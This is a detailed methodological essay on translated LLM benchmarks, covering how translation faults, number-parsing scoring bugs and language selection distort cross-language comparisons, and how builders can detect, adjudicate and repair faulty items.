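When a model scores lower on a translated benchmark than on the original, the gap includes both the model's real weakness in that language and a penalty for faulty translations. If the penalty were the same in Polish and Danish, both gaps would be too large, but the difference between them would still be correct. If the penalty is larger in Polish, a model can look weaker in Polish than in Danish when it is equally good in both.

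*MultiLoKo* found that the effect of machine translation on scores varied widely between languages. Switching from human to machine translation lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's score by 21.6 points in one language and raised it by 10.0 in another. For GPT-4o, the changes ranged from a loss of 21.6 points to a gain of 6.0. With 250 questions per language, a 10-point change is a net change of 25 answers. Hupkes and Bogoychev conclude that machine translation is acceptable for comparing models, but advise caution in using it to decide which languages need improvement.

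Choenni and colleagues are more favourable to machine translation, because scores on the two versions differed by only 2.6 points on average. Their detailed results support Hupkes and Bogoychev's caution, however. These are XLM-R's scores in some of the languages:

| Test | Language | Human translation | Machine translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | Spanish | 83% | 78% |
| XNLI | Hindi | 75% | 80% |
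| XCOPA | Indonesian | 76% | 69% |
| XCOPA | Swahili | 66% | 58% |
| XCOPA | Quechua | 49% | 59% |

The model scores 8 points higher in Spanish than in Hindi on the human translation of XNLI, but 2 points lower on the machine translation. An average over languages can hide such changes. On XCOPA, a commonsense test with two options per question, XLM-R averages 66.3% across all 11 languages on the human translation and 66.5% on the machine translation, although its score rises by 10 points in Quechua and falls by 8 in Swahili.

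These differences show that the choice of translation alone can produce a gap of several points between two languages. Human translators also make mistakes, so the differences don't establish which version is wrong. Unexpectedly low scores from every model in one language are a warning sign of translation errors. This happened with French on the uncorrected MGSM, where the gap was sometimes larger than in Swahili or Telugu.

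Some claims involving two languages are safer. If translation errors lower two models' Telugu scores by about the same amount, a builder can still tell which model loses more when the test switches from English to Telugu, but not how much of either loss is due to the model.

### A five-point gap with 200 reviewed items

In the earlier example, two native speakers judged 200 translations, and their judgements implied that between 2% and 18% of the items were faulty. After a third reviewer's check, the estimate was about 8%.

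Suppose a model scores 5 points lower on this translation than in English. How much of that gap the faults can explain depends on how many items are faulty and how much each one lowers the chance of a correct answer:

| Faulty items | Each costs 7 points | Each costs 50 points | Each costs a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| 8% | 0.6 | 4 | 8 |
| 18% | 1.3 | 9 | 18 |

If 2% of the items are faulty and each fault turns a correct answer into a wrong one, the faults explain 2 of the 5 points, and the other 3 can be attributed to the model. If 18% are faulty, they could explain a gap more than three times as large. The builder therefore can't attribute the gap to the model based on the two annotators' judgments. The third reviewer's estimate of 8% doesn't change this, because that many faults could also explain the whole gap.

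The low estimate is uncertain too, because it is based on only four items that both annotators rejected. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 5.0%, and faults in 5% of the items could be just enough to explain the gap.

The first column probably understates the effect of faulty items, because it is based on the drop for flagged errors in EU20. GPT-5.2's flags there cover 63% of the answers, while the two native speakers each rejected only 6% of the items. The native speakers probably picked out worse errors, which should lower scores on the affected items by more than 7 points. If 18% of items are faulty, a 28-point drop on those items would explain the whole gap; if 8% are faulty, the drop would have to be 63 points. To attribute the gap to the model, a benchmark builder therefore has to show either that few items are faulty or that models can still answer most of the faulty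 ones.

The gap also has a margin of error. If the model solves 15% of the items in only one of the two versions, the margin is about 1.7 points on a 2,000-item benchmark. On the 200 reviewed items alone, it would be 5.3 points, so a 5-point gap would be unreliable even if the translation were perfect.

When annotators agree more closely in one language than in another, this uncertainty becomes unequal. In the next example, the acceptance rates are the same in German and Telugu, but the German annotators share ten of their 12 rejections:

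| | German | Telugu |
|---|---|---|
| Measured gap to English | 10 points | 14 points |
| Items rejected by each annotator | 12 of 200 | 12 of 200 |
| Items rejected by both | 10 | 4 |
| Cohen's kappa | .82 | .29 |
| Estimated share of faulty items | 5% to 7% | 2% to 18% |
| Gap left for the model, if each fault costs a correct answer | 3 to 5 points | −4 to 12 points |

The model may be much weaker in Telugu than in German, or even better in Telugu than in English, and the extra 4 points in the measured gap don't show which. More German reviews would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty is in Telugu.

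Kappa alone isn't a good guide to where more reviews are needed, because it also falls when nearly all the judgements are the same. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann and colleagues had three people per language judge whether exam and quiz questions required knowledge of a particular culture or region. Fleiss' kappa was lower for Danish (.25) than for Norwegian (.44), although all three annotators agreed on 84% of the Danish questions and only 65% of the Norwegian ones. Benchmark builders should also look at the number of disputed items when allocating reviewers.

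### Scores that are too high

Machine translation can also make a model look better than it is. On the human translation of XCOPA into Quechua, XLM-R scored 49%, no better than guessing between two options. Its 59% on the machine translation would suggest that it understands some Quechua. Choenni and colleagues suspect that translationese explains such increases. In *MultiLoKo*, the average score across models was higher on the machine translation in Russian, Swedish and Urdu. A builder who assumes that translation errors can only lower scores would conclude that the real gap between languages is no larger than the measured one, but in these cases it could be larger.

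Another overestimate comes from the choice of languages. Choenni and colleagues used the translation model NLLB to translate their four tests into up to 198 languages. They compared models' scores in the languages that the original tests cover with scores in the wider set. The averages were similar for languages with plenty of training text, but for those with little (low-resource languages), the averages were usually higher in the original selection. On XCOPA, XLM-R averaged 66.4% in the low-resource languages that the test originally covered and 61.7% in the wider low-resource group. BLOOMz averaged 63.0% and 54.3%. Aya-101 was an exception, with slightly lower scores in the original selection on two of its three tests.

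Both averages in each comparison come from machine translations, so the choice of languages causes the overestimate. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors*, Thellmann and colleagues cite the study as evidence that machine-translated tests may overestimate models, but these comparisons don't show that. In *Gold vs. Translation*, they attribute a similar finding about commonly tested low-resource languages to a 2025 study by Rajaee and colleagues.

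NLLB may also translate rarely tested languages less well, in which case translation errors would explain some of the lower scores. Choenni and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between NLLB's translation quality and the models' scores, which makes this less likely. However, they measured quality on 100 general sentences per language, not on the test questions.

### Translated tests and tests written in the language

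A translated test may rank models reliably and still measure the wrong thing. *Gold vs. Translation* compares the rankings of 29 models on translated MMLU and on tests written in Nordic and Baltic languages, using Kendall's tau to measure how well they agree. The 29 models form 406 pairs, of which about 22 change order between two tests when tau is .89 and about 100 when it is .51.

Large, capable models tend to do well on every test, so high agreement isn't surprising. The researchers therefore first predicted each model's score on the local test from its size and its Belebele score in the same language. They then added the translated MMLU score and measured how much more of the variation between models this explained.

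| Test written in the language | Kendall's tau | Extra variation explained | Evidence that MMLU adds information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and professional exams | .89 | 12.8% | Robust |
| Estonian school exams | .88 | 2.4% | Robust |
| INCLUDE exam questions, Lithuanian | .87 | 7.6% | Robust |
| Quiz from Norway's public broadcaster | .85 | 4.1% | Robust |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | .82 | 0.9% | Marginal |
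| INCLUDE exam questions, Estonian | .72 | 5.9% | Marginal |
| SwedishFacts | .51 | 3.5% | Not significant |

The evidence counts as robust only if it holds whichever one of the 17 model families the researchers leave out. The translated test is most informative where it covers the same subjects as the local test, as with the Swedish exams. It can still be informative when the local test includes local content, as with the Norwegian quiz, which is partly about Norwegian culture and geography.

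Translated tests may predict well even if adding translated MMLU explains only slightly more of the variation, because the method measures what it adds to Belebele, which is itself a translated test. For the Estonian school exams, model size and Belebele already explain 95.4% of the variation, which leaves MMLU little to add. The rankings may also agree so well partly because the models range from under 1.7 billion parameters to at least 70 billion. A translated test could be a poorer guide among models of similar strength.

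*MultiLoKo* includes a similar comparison, between questions that native speakers of each language wrote about local topics and human translations of the English questions. The 11 models ranked the same on both sets, but a model's score in a single language could differ by up to 22 points. The local questions vary in difficulty between languages, so they aren't a better basis for comparing languages. Tagalog had the second-highest average score on them, and Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that its questions were easier.

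*The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* makes the strongest claim against translated tests. It reports a correlation with human judgement of .68 for localised tests and .47 for translated ones, but both figures come from a single comparison in Chinese, between a test made from Chinese exams and translated MMLU. The human judgements are the ratings of 30 models in Chatbot Arena, so the study doesn't test how well translated tests predict scores on local ones. With 30 models, the 95% confidence interval around .47 runs from about .14 to .71, although the difference between the two correlations is probably less uncertain than this interval suggests, because both tests used the same models.

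Two other translated tests in the study, ARC (.82) and MGSM (.86), had higher correlations in Chinese than the local exams. The paper suggests that reasoning depends less on language and suffers less from poor translation. The subject of a test affected these correlations more than whether it was translated. Translation quality seems to have mattered even less, since the correlations for Global-MMLU, which includes human translations, were only .004 to .028 higher than those for machine-translated MMLU in the five languages studied.

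## Finding faulty questions from the models' answers

If 5% of the items in a benchmark are faulty, a reviewer who reads 100 of them at random will find about five. The models' answers can help the reviewer choose items that are more likely to be faulty. An item that a model solves in English and fails in Danish may contain a translation error, and so may an item that nearly every strong model fails.

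### Right in English, wrong in translation

Plaza, Melero and colleagues (2024), in *Spanish and LLM Benchmarks*, looked for items of the first kind. They translated 1,194 MMLU questions on philosophy, US foreign policy and miscellaneous topics into Spanish, once with Azure Translator and once with ChatGPT. GPT-4 then answered the English originals and both translations. Two experts independently examined every question it had answered correctly in English but wrongly in Spanish. They corrected the faulty translations and put the questions to GPT-4 again.

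| | Azure Translator | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Right in English, wrong in Spanish | 69 | 57 |
| Of these, with a translation error | 59 (86%) | 25 (44%) |
| Right after correction | 34 (49%) | 16 (28%) |
| Still wrong | 35 | 41 |

The 16 may really be 14, because the paper's count and percentage for one subject disagree.

In one question, Azure Translator turned the painter John Constable into *Juan Alguacil*, using a Spanish word for a kind of constable, but left the other three painters' names unchanged. GPT-4 chose Joshua Reynolds. In another question, both programs translated "American multiplication table", which refers to the rapid growth of the US population, word for word. GPT-4 got both versions wrong. Plaza and colleagues say that Spanish has no equivalent phrase, so a better translation can't fix the question.

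Of the Azure failures, 86% had translation errors, but correcting the errors reversed only 49% of the failures. The lower figure is the better estimate of how many failures the errors caused, since the model still answered 25 of the 59 mistranslated questions incorrectly after correction. The last row of the table is consistent with this, as about 3% of the questions were still answered incorrectly whichever program translated them. GPT-4 may find these questions harder in Spanish.

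Even 49% is probably too high. The paper's totals imply that GPT-4 also solved 21 questions in Azure's Spanish that it had failed in English. Some of those changes must be luck, because a model doesn't always give the same answer twice. A model will tend to do better on a second attempt at questions selected because it failed them, even if nobody changes a word. Plaza and colleagues acknowledge this randomness but don't measure it. A benchmark builder can measure it by asking the model the uncorrected translations a second time.

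The method also misses errors that don't change the answer and items that translation has made easier. For example, it would never list the item in which a Ukrainian verb ending reveals the answer "bed". Reading items like the 21 that changed in the other direction would catch some of these.

### Items that most strong models fail

A single model can fail a sound item by chance, but nine out of ten strong models are less likely to. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, tested how well such failures identify wrong answer keys. They gave seven benchmarks to 114 models and ranked the items by how often the ten best models disagreed with the key. Of the top 200 items, 91.5% had a wrong key. When they ranked the items by disagreement among all the models instead, 73.5% did, presumably because weak models also fail items that are merely hard.

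Land and Bikel's own measure did slightly better, at 95%. It compares how well the answers to an item fit two patterns, one in which stronger models choose the keyed answer more often and one in which they choose it less often. If the second fits better, the key is probably wrong. These percentages may all be too high, because GPT-5.4 classified keys as wrong based on the judgements of several strong models, so both the flags and the evidence used to check them came from strong models.

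Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use related statistics, including the correlation between models' success on one question and their total scores. This correlation should be positive, since better models should be more likely to answer each question correctly. Across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of the questions flagged this way. On GSM8K, though, no single statistic found all the invalid questions.

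With a translated benchmark, the builder can calculate the correlation in both languages. If it is negative in both English and Danish, the English question or the answer key is probably at fault. The translation is the first thing to check if the correlation is negative only in Danish.

Flagging the items that most strong models fail works best on older tests that these models have nearly mastered, because they fail few of the sound items. Suppose 5% of a test's items are faulty and half of those are flagged. If 1% of the sound items are also flagged, about 72% of the flagged items are faulty. If the test is hard and 20% of the sound items are flagged, only about 12% of the flagged items are faulty.

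### The faults in MGSM

MGSM was such a test when Peter and colleagues examined it. Professionals had translated its 250 problems, so few people had reason to suspect the text. The German version nevertheless contained these changes:

| English | German version means |
|---|---|
| How many girls are not in the scouts | How many girls are in the scouts |
| Round prices to the nearest dollar | Round prices up to the next dollar |
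| An orange costs 5 less than a watermelon | An orange costs 5 times less |
| Every second glass costs 60% of the price | Each additional glass costs 60% |
| Tuesday | Thursday |

Most of these change the calculation. At $5 for a full-price glass, four glasses cost $16 in the English version of the question and $14 in the German one. A model that understands German perfectly will answer $14, and the scoring program will mark that answer wrong.

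Peter and colleagues found and repaired the faults in a loop:

1. They gave each question to several models and picked out translations that most of the strong ones failed.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro translated these questions again.
3. Gemini compared the new version with the English to check that it had kept all the relevant facts.
4. The models tried the new version. If they still failed, the researchers repeated the process, or rewrote the English question if they considered it ambiguous.

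The researchers found most of the ambiguous English questions through repeated failures in step 4. They changed 22 of the 250 questions, choosing and refining wording that Gemini had suggested. One question asks how long it takes to prepare 60 potatoes at 95 seconds each, but doesn't specify whether the answer should be in minutes (95) or seconds (5,700). Another asks how much more likely one event is than another "as a percentage", when the probabilities are 50% and 25%. The answer key gives 25, but 100 is just as defensible, because the first event is twice as likely. A third includes starfish in a count of fish.

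One question clearly did not match its answer key. In the question, Adrien's salary was 30% higher than Lylah's, which leads to a combined salary of about $99,077 four years later. The key gives $95,200, which is correct only if Lylah's salary was 30% lower than Adrien's. The researchers changed the wording to fit the key. They could have changed the key instead, but either correction makes the item different from the one earlier models answered, so scores on the corrected dataset, MGSM-Rev2, are not directly comparable with older MGSM scores.

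### When the scoring program misreads a number

Some of the failures had nothing to do with the questions. Peter and colleagues began with a widely used scoring program from Kaggle, a data-science website. It deletes commas, takes the last number after the word for "answer" and treats a point as a decimal point. This suits English but not French, in which the models often used other separators. The revised program takes the last number in the reply, drops two final zeros after a comma or point, and then removes all separators. The published code gives these results:

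| Model writes | Kaggle program reads | Revised program reads |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2000 | 2000 |
| 2.000 | 2 | 2000 |
| 2 000 | 000 | 2000 |
| 18,00 | 1800 | 18 |
| 12.5 | 12.5 | 125 |

The last row shows why the revised program isn't a general solution. It works on MGSM because every answer there is a whole number, and Peter and colleagues warn against reusing it elsewhere without changes.

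Misread numbers accounted for 10.0 points of GPT-5's 17.6-point gap between English and French, and correcting the questions as well left a gap of only 1.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nearly as much to the scoring program, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost much less and DeepSeek V3 lost nothing:

| Accuracy in French | Original | Numbers read correctly | Questions corrected too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.0% | 90.0% | 98.4% |
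| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4% | 91.2% | 98.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.4% | 91.2% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 91.2% | 91.2% | 98.8% |

On the original figures, DeepSeek V3 beats GPT-5 by 11.2 points. The two models write large numbers differently, and the lead shrinks to 1.2 points once the scoring program reads those numbers correctly. Translation errors often lower all models' scores by similar amounts and leave the ranking intact, but a scoring fault can affect only some models and so change the ranking even within a single language.

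In the middle column, four models from four developers all score 90% or 91%, which suggests that they were failing mostly the same questions. Correcting the questions raised all four scores by 7.6 to 8.8 points.

These effects could not have been predicted from a table of national conventions. German also uses a point to separate thousands, but the revised program didn't change any of the 11 models' German scores. On the Bengali questions, Google's Gemma 3 27B often answered in Bengali numerals, which the original program couldn't match to the key. Converting them, along with the other scoring changes, raised its accuracy from 45.2% to 86.4%, and correcting the questions raised it to 91.2%.

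When models solve an item in English and fail it in French, the cause may be a translation error or a number misread during scoring. The model's reply is therefore the first thing to check. If it contains the right answer, the translation may be fine.

### Whether the repairs themselves closed the gap

After all the corrections, the gap between a model's best and worst languages was 1.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.6 for GPT-5 and 2.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of them scored highest in English. Peter and colleagues conclude that the gap effectively disappears for the strongest models.

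The loop misses errors that models can correct by guessing. Most models solved the question in which Tuesday had become Thursday, because they could work out which day was intended. The researchers found that error only by reading the text. A weaker model might not guess correctly, so a question can pass the check and still be unfair to other models.

The opposite problem is more serious for the conclusion. The loop sends back every question that most strong models fail, whatever the reason. For example, they may fail a Telugu question because it contains a correct but rare word. If Gemini replaces it with a common word and the models then succeed, the test no longer shows a real weakness in Telugu. Repeated attempts also make it easier for a question to pass by chance. If a new version has a 70% chance of passing each time, it has a 97% chance of passing at least once in three tries. A small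 gap for the strongest models is therefore partly a result of the method.

Two other findings strengthen this suspicion. When Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the changes by type, the largest group made the wording clearer or more precise, and corrections of wrong values came second. Some questions may therefore have become easier without having been wrong. The new text is also machine translation, which Du and colleagues found easier for models than human translation in all their comparisons. On PAWS-X, a test of recognising paraphrases, models lost 2.0 to 8.7 points in the four languages with human translations and at most 1.5 in the nine with translations by a language model, even though those nine included Swahili and Thai.

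The corrections clearly didn't make the Swahili questions so easy that any model could solve them, because the weaker models still scored much lower in Swahili than in English. The gap fell from 22.0 to 18.4 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and only from 13.2 to 12.0 for Gemma 3 12B. Errors such as the lost "not" also undoubtedly needed correcting. Much of the original gap certainly came from faulty questions, but for the strongest models it's impossible to tell how much of the last few points came from real repairs and how much from easier wording.

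A builder can check for this side effect by having the same model retranslate some unflagged items and seeing whether scores rise on those too. A safer approach is to have a native speaker who doesn't know which models failed correct only the error in the human translation, and then to test models that were not used to flag or retranslate items.

### Comparing an item at equal ability

Educational testers have long dealt with a similar problem, because students in different countries take the same exam in different languages. They look for *differential item functioning* (DIF), which occurs when people of equal ability from two groups have different chances of solving an item. Comparing how many students solve an item in each language isn't enough to find it, since one group may know the subject better. The Mantel–Haenszel method, a common alternative, sorts the test-takers into bands by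 total score and compares the groups within each band.

Suppose 300 students take a physics test in English and 300 take it in Danish. One item asks about a stopping distance, but the Danish version asks about a stopping time. The invented results are:

| Total score | English: right | English: wrong | Danish: right | Danish: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 32 | 48 | 30 | 90 |
| Middle | 70 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
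| High | 108 | 12 | 64 | 16 |

Overall, 70% of the English group and 48% of the Danish group solve the item, a difference of 22 points. But the English group has more students in the high band. Within each band the difference is smaller, at 15, 20 and 10 points.

The method combines the bands into one odds ratio. If A and B are the numbers of right and wrong answers in English, C and D are the same for Danish, and N is the number of students in the band, then

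α = sum of (A × D / N) / sum of (B × C / N)

Each band has 200 students, so

α = (14.4 + 17.5 + 8.64) / (7.2 + 7.5 + 3.84) = 40.54 / 18.54 = 2.19

Among models with equal total scores, the odds of a right answer are about 2.2 times as high in English. An α of 1 would mean no difference.

Testers often convert α to a scale from the Educational Testing Service, a large American testing organisation:

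Δ = −2.35 × ln(α) = −1.84

*Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) gives the usual limits for Δ. An absolute value below 1 is negligible, one from 1 to 1.5 is moderate and one above 1.5 is large. If half of the English students at a given ability level solve an item, a Δ of −1 means that about 40% of Danish students at the same level do, and a Δ of −1.5 means about 35%. Testers use these limits alongside a significance test because, in a large sample, even a trivial difference is statistically significant.

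The Mantel–Haenszel method works best when the item favours the same group at every ability level. If a Danish word ending gives away the answer but only the best students notice, while a clumsy phrase confuses the weakest, the two effects can cancel out. Logistic regression can detect this pattern because it can let the difference between the groups change with ability.

A more basic limit on using DIF to explain a cross-language gap is that it can find items that are worse than the rest of the translation, but can't show that the whole translation is poor. DIF matches students by their total scores, which come from the same translated test. If every Danish item is slightly harder than its English counterpart, the Danish students' totals fall too, so the method matches them with weaker English students and no single item stands out.

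### What testing standards add

The International Test Commission, an association of testing specialists, publishes the main standard for this work. Its *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017) contains 18 guidelines, which cover the process from the decision to translate to documentation. Three apply before translation starts, including one on whether the thing the test measures means the same in both cultures. Few benchmark builders check this for subjects such as American property law. Another four guidelines concern confirmation, meaning evidence from real test-takers that the adapted version works.

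According to *Evaluating guidelines for test adaptations* (Sireci, Harter and Ehrlich, 2006), the Commission's guidelines and the American testing standards both require expert judgement and statistical checks of the translated items. The statistics can show that an item behaves oddly but not why. An expert who examines it may find a mistranslation, an unfamiliar setting or no cause.

PISA, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds, provides source versions of its questions in English and French. Working from both can reveal ambiguities, because the French translator has already had to decide who "they" refers to where the English leaves it open. Countries normally commission two independent translations, have a third person merge them, and submit the result to outside verifiers. Students then take the questions in a field trial before the main survey, so the organisers can drop or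 repair any that work differently in one country.

The field trial is the easiest step for benchmark builders to copy. Running a dozen models on a draft takes little time, and the builders can still change the items without making published scores obsolete.

### Why models make poor test-takers

Using models instead of students causes problems that testing a dozen models, or even a hundred, doesn't fully solve. The first is that the same models are tested on both versions, and their total scores in Danish partly reflect their proficiency in the language. There is no obvious way to decide which Danish and English scores represent equal ability.

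Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, get around this with *anchor items*. They gave the original MGSM to 102 models with fewer than 20 billion parameters and selected the 63 questions whose difficulty ranking varied least across the languages. They used these anchors to put each language on the same scale as English, then tested the other 187 questions. On average, 48.3% of those questions were significantly harder or easier than in English. The rate ranged from 34% to 63% and was highest in Swahili and Telugu. On Global MMLU, the average was 31.8%.

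These percentages are much too high to be the share of faulty translations. Once the scoring program read GPT-5's numbers correctly, the model solved at least 90% of the original questions in every language, so at most a tenth could have been too badly damaged for a strong model to solve. Small models may fail a Telugu question because they don't know one of its words, and the item then shows DIF although the translation is correct. The choice of anchors may also add flags, since the researchers used the same answers to pick the most stable items and to run the test.

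Most benchmark builders have far fewer than 100 models. Suppose 30 models form three bands of ten, and in each band seven solve an item in English and five solve it in Danish. Δ is about −2, which counts as large, but the Mantel–Haenszel test statistic is only 1.6, well below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. For the 600 students, the statistic is 16.4. With so few models, the test will miss many faulty items unless the damage is extreme.

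Models from one developer also share training data and methods, so their answers are not independent evidence. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* about their own comparison of 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on requests that a model should refuse. They flagged 13 of the 398 items when they matched the models on overall score, but only one flag remained when they matched them separately on each of three types of request. The same could happen with a translated test that mixes mathematics and law. If models' scores drop more in Danish law than in Danish mathematics, matching on the total score could make many sound law questions look faulty.

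Choosing models from different developers may not solve the problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied 15 small models making rough estimates of unknown quantities. Their errors on individual items had an average correlation of .83, or about .65 when extreme items were given less weight, and models from the same family were not clearly more alike than the rest. An audit found possible errors in 5.5% of the answer keys, but removing those items hardly changed the size of the shared errors, so the models were mostly making the same mistakes on sound questions.

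Agreement among models is therefore a reason to read an item, but never enough to reject it. For a builder with ten or 20 models, a simple count of how many strong models solve the English version of each item but fail the translation is more useful than an odds ratio. A native speaker then reads the items with the highest counts alongside the English, the answer key and the models' replies. The speaker also reads some items that all the models answered correctly, because errors like Thursday will be found there.

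## Settling disagreements, correcting questions and reporting quality

After reviewers and models flag suspect items, the benchmark's builder has to settle disagreements between annotators, decide what to do with each item, and explain the process to users.

### From two judgements to one

*MultiGlobeQA* (Böckling, Nosova and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually complete procedure. The benchmark asks geographical questions, such as how far one town is from another, in English and 16 other languages. The team translated 315 question templates with Google's translation service, then filled in the place names. Each template produces about 146 questions per language on average, so one bad translation can spoil many questions.

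Two people per language compared every translated template with the English. They labelled it correct, in need of better phrasing, or incorrect, and supplied a correction unless they had labelled it correct. Fixed rules then combined their judgements:

1. If both labelled the translation correct, it stayed as it was.
2. If their labels differed, the stricter annotator's judgement won.
3. If their corrections were identical, the team used that text.
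4. If the labels matched but the corrections differed, a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, chose between them.

On average, both annotators accepted 53% of the templates, their labels differed for 30%, and 11% went to the model. The table shows six of the 16 languages.

| Language | Corrected by at least one annotator | Same label | Alpha | Sent to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | 12.9% | 90.5% | .48 | 0.6% |
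| French | 25.6% | 74.3% | −.10 | 0% |
| Greek | 59.0% | 78.5% | .59 | 9.2% |
| Russian | 70.0% | 49.2% | .16 | 18.3% |
| Turkish | 76.3% | 58.0% | .52 | 26.8% |
| Georgian | 77.9% | 56.1% | .37 | 32.8% |

A correction rate is a poor measure of how serious the faults are. Turkish and Georgian have nearly the same rate, but annotators chose "incorrect" in 29% of Turkish judgements and 16% of Georgian ones.

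The model was given the English, the original translation and the two corrections in random order, without being told who wrote each one. It could pick one or call them equivalent, but it couldn't write its own translation. Its instructions put intact gaps for the names first, then meaning, grammar and technical terms, with natural phrasing used only to break ties. In four languages, a third annotator agreed with at least 88.9% of the model's choices.

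Choosing between two corrections is a fairly safe job for a language model, because a person wrote each one and a wrong choice does limited harm. The main weakness is that the model couldn't reject both. A "neither" option would let it pass such items to another person.

The rule of accepting the stricter annotator's judgement is based on the assumption that people overlook faults more often than they invent them. In a sample of six languages, a third annotator agreed almost perfectly with the resulting decisions. The rule does little harm when it leads to an edit, since at worst one good sentence replaces another. It would be a bad rule for deleting items, because a single overly strict annotator could remove much of the test.

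The French templates show another drawback. Judging by the published percentages, at least one annotator corrected about 80 of them, but both corrected only about two. One annotator never used the label "incorrect", while the other used it about 60 times. Böckling and colleagues call this a difference in calibration and point out that the rule settled every French case without the model. But this also means that nearly every French correction rests on the opinion of one annotator, with whom the other disagreed.

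A simple rule can break ties without a model. For *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), two people checked the same 100 paraphrases in each of English, Russian and Serbian. When both corrected a sentence differently, the researchers used one person's version for odd-numbered items and the other's for even-numbered items. They needed this rule for at most 14 sentences, in Serbian. It favours neither person but takes no account of quality, so it only makes sense when both versions are acceptable.

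In a discussion, one annotator can point out a fault that the other missed, which no rule can do. But annotators may also defer to whoever sounds more certain, or accept what is already on the page. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) had raters review error marks made by others. Agreement between separate groups of raters rose, so the second look helped. The researchers also planted false marks, and the median rater left 8.8% of them unchanged in Chinese-to-English translations and 13.5% in English-to-German. One rater kept 78.8%. A third annotator should therefore judge an item before seeing the first two verdicts.

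*M-GATE* avoided disagreements by discarding any sentence that a reviewer rejected and collecting new ones. It kept about 83% of the candidates. This works well when authors can keep writing sentences in each language, but a translated test has a limited number of English items, and an item dropped in one language has to be dropped in all of them.

### Unclear instructions or real variation

In MultiGlobeQA, the Russian and Greek annotators both chose "correct" in about 51% of their judgements, yet alpha was .16 in Russian and .59 in Greek. Agreement can be low simply because the judgements lack variety, as when annotators accept nearly everything, but that can't explain the Russian result. Of the templates that at least one annotator corrected, both corrected about two thirds in Greek and only 40% in Russian. Most of the Russian complaints were about phrasing. The two annotators may have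 needed clearer instructions about how clumsy a sentence can be before it counts as unnatural, or they may just disagree about what sounds natural.

A builder can check whether unclear instructions caused the disagreement by writing a more precise rule with a few examples and giving both annotators 50 new items. If agreement rises, the instructions were the problem. It also helps to have each annotator judge some old items again after two weeks. An annotator who contradicts their earlier answers doesn't have a clear standard. If each annotator is consistent but they still differ from each other, the disagreement is probably real.

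How to settle a disagreement also depends on what the annotators disagree about. The Icelandic annotators who reviewed HellaSwag disagreed only about whether items were "flawed" or "severely flawed", so the builder could define those labels more clearly or merge them. But no instruction will settle a disagreement over a Spanish word that is normal in Mexico and odd in Spain. The builder can look for a word that speakers in both countries accept, or state which variety of Spanish the benchmark tests. Training the annotators until they agree would only hide the variation from users.

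### Edit, retranslate, localise, drop or replace

The smallest correction that fixes an item is usually the best, because a larger rewrite might also change the item's difficulty. It would then be unclear whether the correction or the change in difficulty had affected the score. Thellmann and colleagues asked the people who marked errors in EU20 to correct each faulty item with minimal edits.

Errors of meaning should be corrected first. In their automatic review of EU20, Thellmann and colleagues counted the errors that at least two of three language models agreed on. Depending on the test, 74% to 88% of the meaning errors were major, compared with 2% to 7% of the errors in fluency and style.

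| Fault | Example | Usual decision |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong word or number | 2 miles becomes 3 km | Edit |
| Missing or garbled text | The Icelandic word for "gases" 399 times in a row | Retranslate |
| Foreign setting that doesn't affect the answer | Shop prices in dollars | Localise, keeping the numbers |
| Fault in the English | Preparation time with no unit | Repair in every language |
| Wordplay or a phrase with no equivalent | "American multiplication table" | Drop in every language, replace if possible |

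Localising is the riskiest of these decisions. Automatically replacing English names is usually harmless in arithmetic problems, but one program turned Louis Pasteur into Louis Guðmundsson. A person should approve every localised item and check that the answer key is still correct.

An edit in one place can create a mismatch elsewhere. *SEATauBench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents serve customers in Southeast Asian languages, compared the product names in 14,890 translated order entries with the official translations and found 2,849 that didn't match. If an agent can't find a product because the order and the catalogue use different words for it, the agent will look worse at the language than it is. After approving 2,894 corrections of all kinds, the team checked the corrected files again for structure, consistency and text that should have stayed unchanged.

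The models then have to answer the corrected items again, but one new right answer is weak evidence that the correction made the difference. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) put the same 294 questions to 14 models twice with identical settings, and 5.4% of the answers changed from right to wrong or vice versa.

### Why an item has to go in every language

Suppose a model is equally good in English, Danish and Telugu. It solves 81 of 90 easy items and 2 of 10 hard ones. The ten hard items are long, their Telugu translations are all faulty, and the builder drops them only from the Telugu version.

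| | English | Danish | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy items solved | 81 of 90 | 81 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Hard items solved | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | Dropped |
| Score if dropped only in Telugu | 83% | 83% | 90% |
| Score if dropped everywhere | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The model now seems to be seven points better in Telugu than in English, though its Telugu has not changed. Dropping the ten items from every language version removes the false gap.

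Dropping an item from every language when its translation is faulty in any one of them removes more items as languages are added. If 2% of the items are faulty in each of 20 languages, and the faults are unrelated, a third of the benchmark would be lost (1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%). Repair should therefore come first, with dropping as the last resort.

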